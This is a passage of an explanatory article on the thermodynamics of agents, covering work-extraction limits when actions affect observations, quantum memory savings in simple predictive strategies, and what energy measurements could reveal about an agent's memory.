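### When actions have effects

In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption. In their percept-action loop, an agent and its environment take turns changing one physical carrier, such as a box containing one molecule. The agent writes an action on the carrier, the environment turns the action into an observation (a "percept"), and the agent replaces the observation with its next action.

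In each round, the agent can gain at most as many units of work as it adds bits of entropy to its memory and the carrier:

$$W_t \leq H(M_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) - H(M_t, O_t)$$

One round's final memory is the next round's starting memory, so the memory's own entropy cancels over a long run. The best average is

$$W = H(A_t \mid M_t) - H(O_t \mid M_t)$$

Here $H(A_t \mid M_t)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the agent's latest action given its memory, and $H(O_t \mid M_t)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the observation that follows. So the agent gains most if little can be inferred from its memory about what it has just done, but a lot can be predicted about what it will observe next.

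An environment's *work capacity* is the highest average work that any agent with a finite memory can reach or approach. An environment that returns every action unchanged has a capacity of zero, because an agent can predict each observation only as well as it remembers the action.

Fiderer and colleagues call an agent *maximally predictive* if its memory contains everything in the past, including its latest action, that helps to predict the next observation. On average over a long run,

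$$I(\text{past actions and observations};\, O_t \mid M_t) = 0$$

This concerns only the memory that changes. Every agent is also assumed to have a complete and correct description of itself and its environment in a fixed memory, so an agent that forgets which actions it took still knows what each action would do.

Fiderer and colleagues prove that if actions have no effect on observations, then for any memory size, the most efficient agents are exactly those that predict as well as that size allows, act completely at random, and keep no memory of their actions. But they also prove that when actions do affect observations, there is an environment where, for every memory size, none of the most efficient agents predicts as well as that size allows.

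The example has two actions and two observations. Action 0 always leads to observation 0, while action 1 leads to observation 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| What the agent does | Uncertainty about its action | Uncertainty about the observation | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes 0 half the time and forgets | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Takes 0 with probability 0.71 and forgets | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
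| Takes 0 with probability 0.71 and remembers | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |

The third agent reaches the work capacity of about 0.272 units. The exact probability is $1/\sqrt{2}$. Remembering its action would remove 0.87 bits of uncertainty about the action but only 0.31 bits about the observation, so the agent would lose more than it gained.

The two actions give observation 0 different probabilities, so a maximally predictive agent's memory must always reveal which action it took. The first term in the formula is then zero, and the agent can't gain any work.

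An agent can gain while predicting almost as well as possible, even when every maximally predictive agent loses. Fiderer and colleagues add feedback to the sequence in which a 0 always follows a 1. Suppose the feedback is weak, so that after a 0, the chance of another 0 is 55% if the agent takes action 0 and 45% if it takes action 1. By their formula, even the best maximally predictive agent loses 0.29 units per round. An agent that remembers only the last observation and acts at random still gains 0.33, because the 55% and 45% chances average out. Its memory is missing less than 0.005 bits of the information that would help it predict.

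All these agents aim only to extract energy. Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with other goals for later work. An animal looking for food, for example, may do better to remember its actions, however much energy that takes.

### Quantum memory

The smallest equivalent machine sets a minimum only for classical memory. Quantum memory can use less because its states can overlap, so that no measurement can reliably tell them apart. Elliott and colleagues show that an agent can save memory this way if it has two causal states that can't be told apart with certainty from its actions, whatever sequence of observations it receives. The parity machine can't save any memory, because its next output always shows whether the count was odd or even.

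*Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (Thompson, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which the agent can save memory. Bob keeps asking Alice one of two questions, chosen at random: "Are you hungry?" or "Do you like sheep?" She must repeat her answer if he repeats the question he has just asked, and answer at random if he switches.

A classical Alice has to remember both the last question and her answer, which takes 2 bits because there are four combinations. A quantum Alice needs only one quantum bit, or qubit, which can hold at most 1 bit. We can picture it as an arrow that points up, down, left or right. Alice answers one question by measuring whether the arrow points up or down, and the other by measuring whether it points left or right. Each measurement leaves the arrow pointing in the direction of the answer, so asking the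 same question again gives the same result. Asking the other question gives a random result, because the arrow is sideways on to that measurement.

The quantum Alice also needs less energy. For a given strategy, each bit that an agent's memory keeps about the latest exchange adds one unit to the minimum energy per step, so the classical Alice needs 2 units per answer and the quantum Alice needs 1. The classical Alice's 2 bits contain only 0.5 bits of information about the next exchange, and she wastes the other 1.5 units because she has to answer before she hears the next question, while the quantum Alice wastes 0.5 units.

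The difference in memory can grow without limit. Elliott and colleagues describe a clock that ticks at random intervals and restarts on command. A classical agent that imitates the clock has to remember the time since the last tick or restart, and each halving of the time step adds about 1 bit. But the clock behaves almost identically at two moments close together, so a quantum agent can give them almost identical memory states. If the clock's probabilities vary smoothly, the agent's memory stays below a fixed limit however short the steps are. (This limit is on entropy, so to reach it in practice, many agents would have to run in parallel and share a memory.)

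The minimum memory a behaviour requires therefore depends on both the behaviour and what physics allows. An observer who inferred from Alice's answers that she needed 2 bits would be wrong if Alice had a qubit.

### What an energy measurement could reveal

Energy measurements could reveal some memories that actions can't. A parity machine that observes fair coin tosses and has only its two-position switch needs at least 1 unit of energy per toss. If a second switch always shows the latest toss, the minimum rises to 2 units, although the outputs stay the same. An observer who knew that the machine was running at its minimum could infer that it was keeping an extra bit, but not what that bit recorded, because a second switch that instead showed whether the last toss matched the last output would require the same minimum energy.

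An energy measurement could reveal a predictor's probabilities if the predictor controls how the agent uses energy. When High and Low slide partitions, both leave the molecule free to be anywhere in the box, so their outputs don't distinguish them. But an engineer who measured 0.85 units of work from a single 1 could calculate that the agent had given it a probability of 0.9. The average work would be less informative, since an agent that gave a 1 a probability of 0.5 and one that gave it 0.999 would both gain almost nothing from this source.

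The measurement also has to include the agent's memory, so *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) counts reusable memory as part of the agent. Otherwise, Szilard's engine would seem to produce free energy until it ran out of blank memory.

In practice, these differences would be very hard to detect. Bennett points out that almost all data processing uses far more energy than Landauer's principle requires, though some steps in living cells, such as copying DNA into RNA, come close to being reversible. In an ordinary computer, the heat from the circuits would hide a difference of a few units per symbol. Low energy use wouldn't be good evidence of accurate prediction, since an agent that remembers nothing, forgets its own actions or has a quantum memory might also use little energy.

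Even a perfect energy meter wouldn't detect a predictor that an agent isn't using. When High and Low only press buttons, their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are fixed numbers that neither agent uses or erases, so keeping one takes no more energy than keeping the other.
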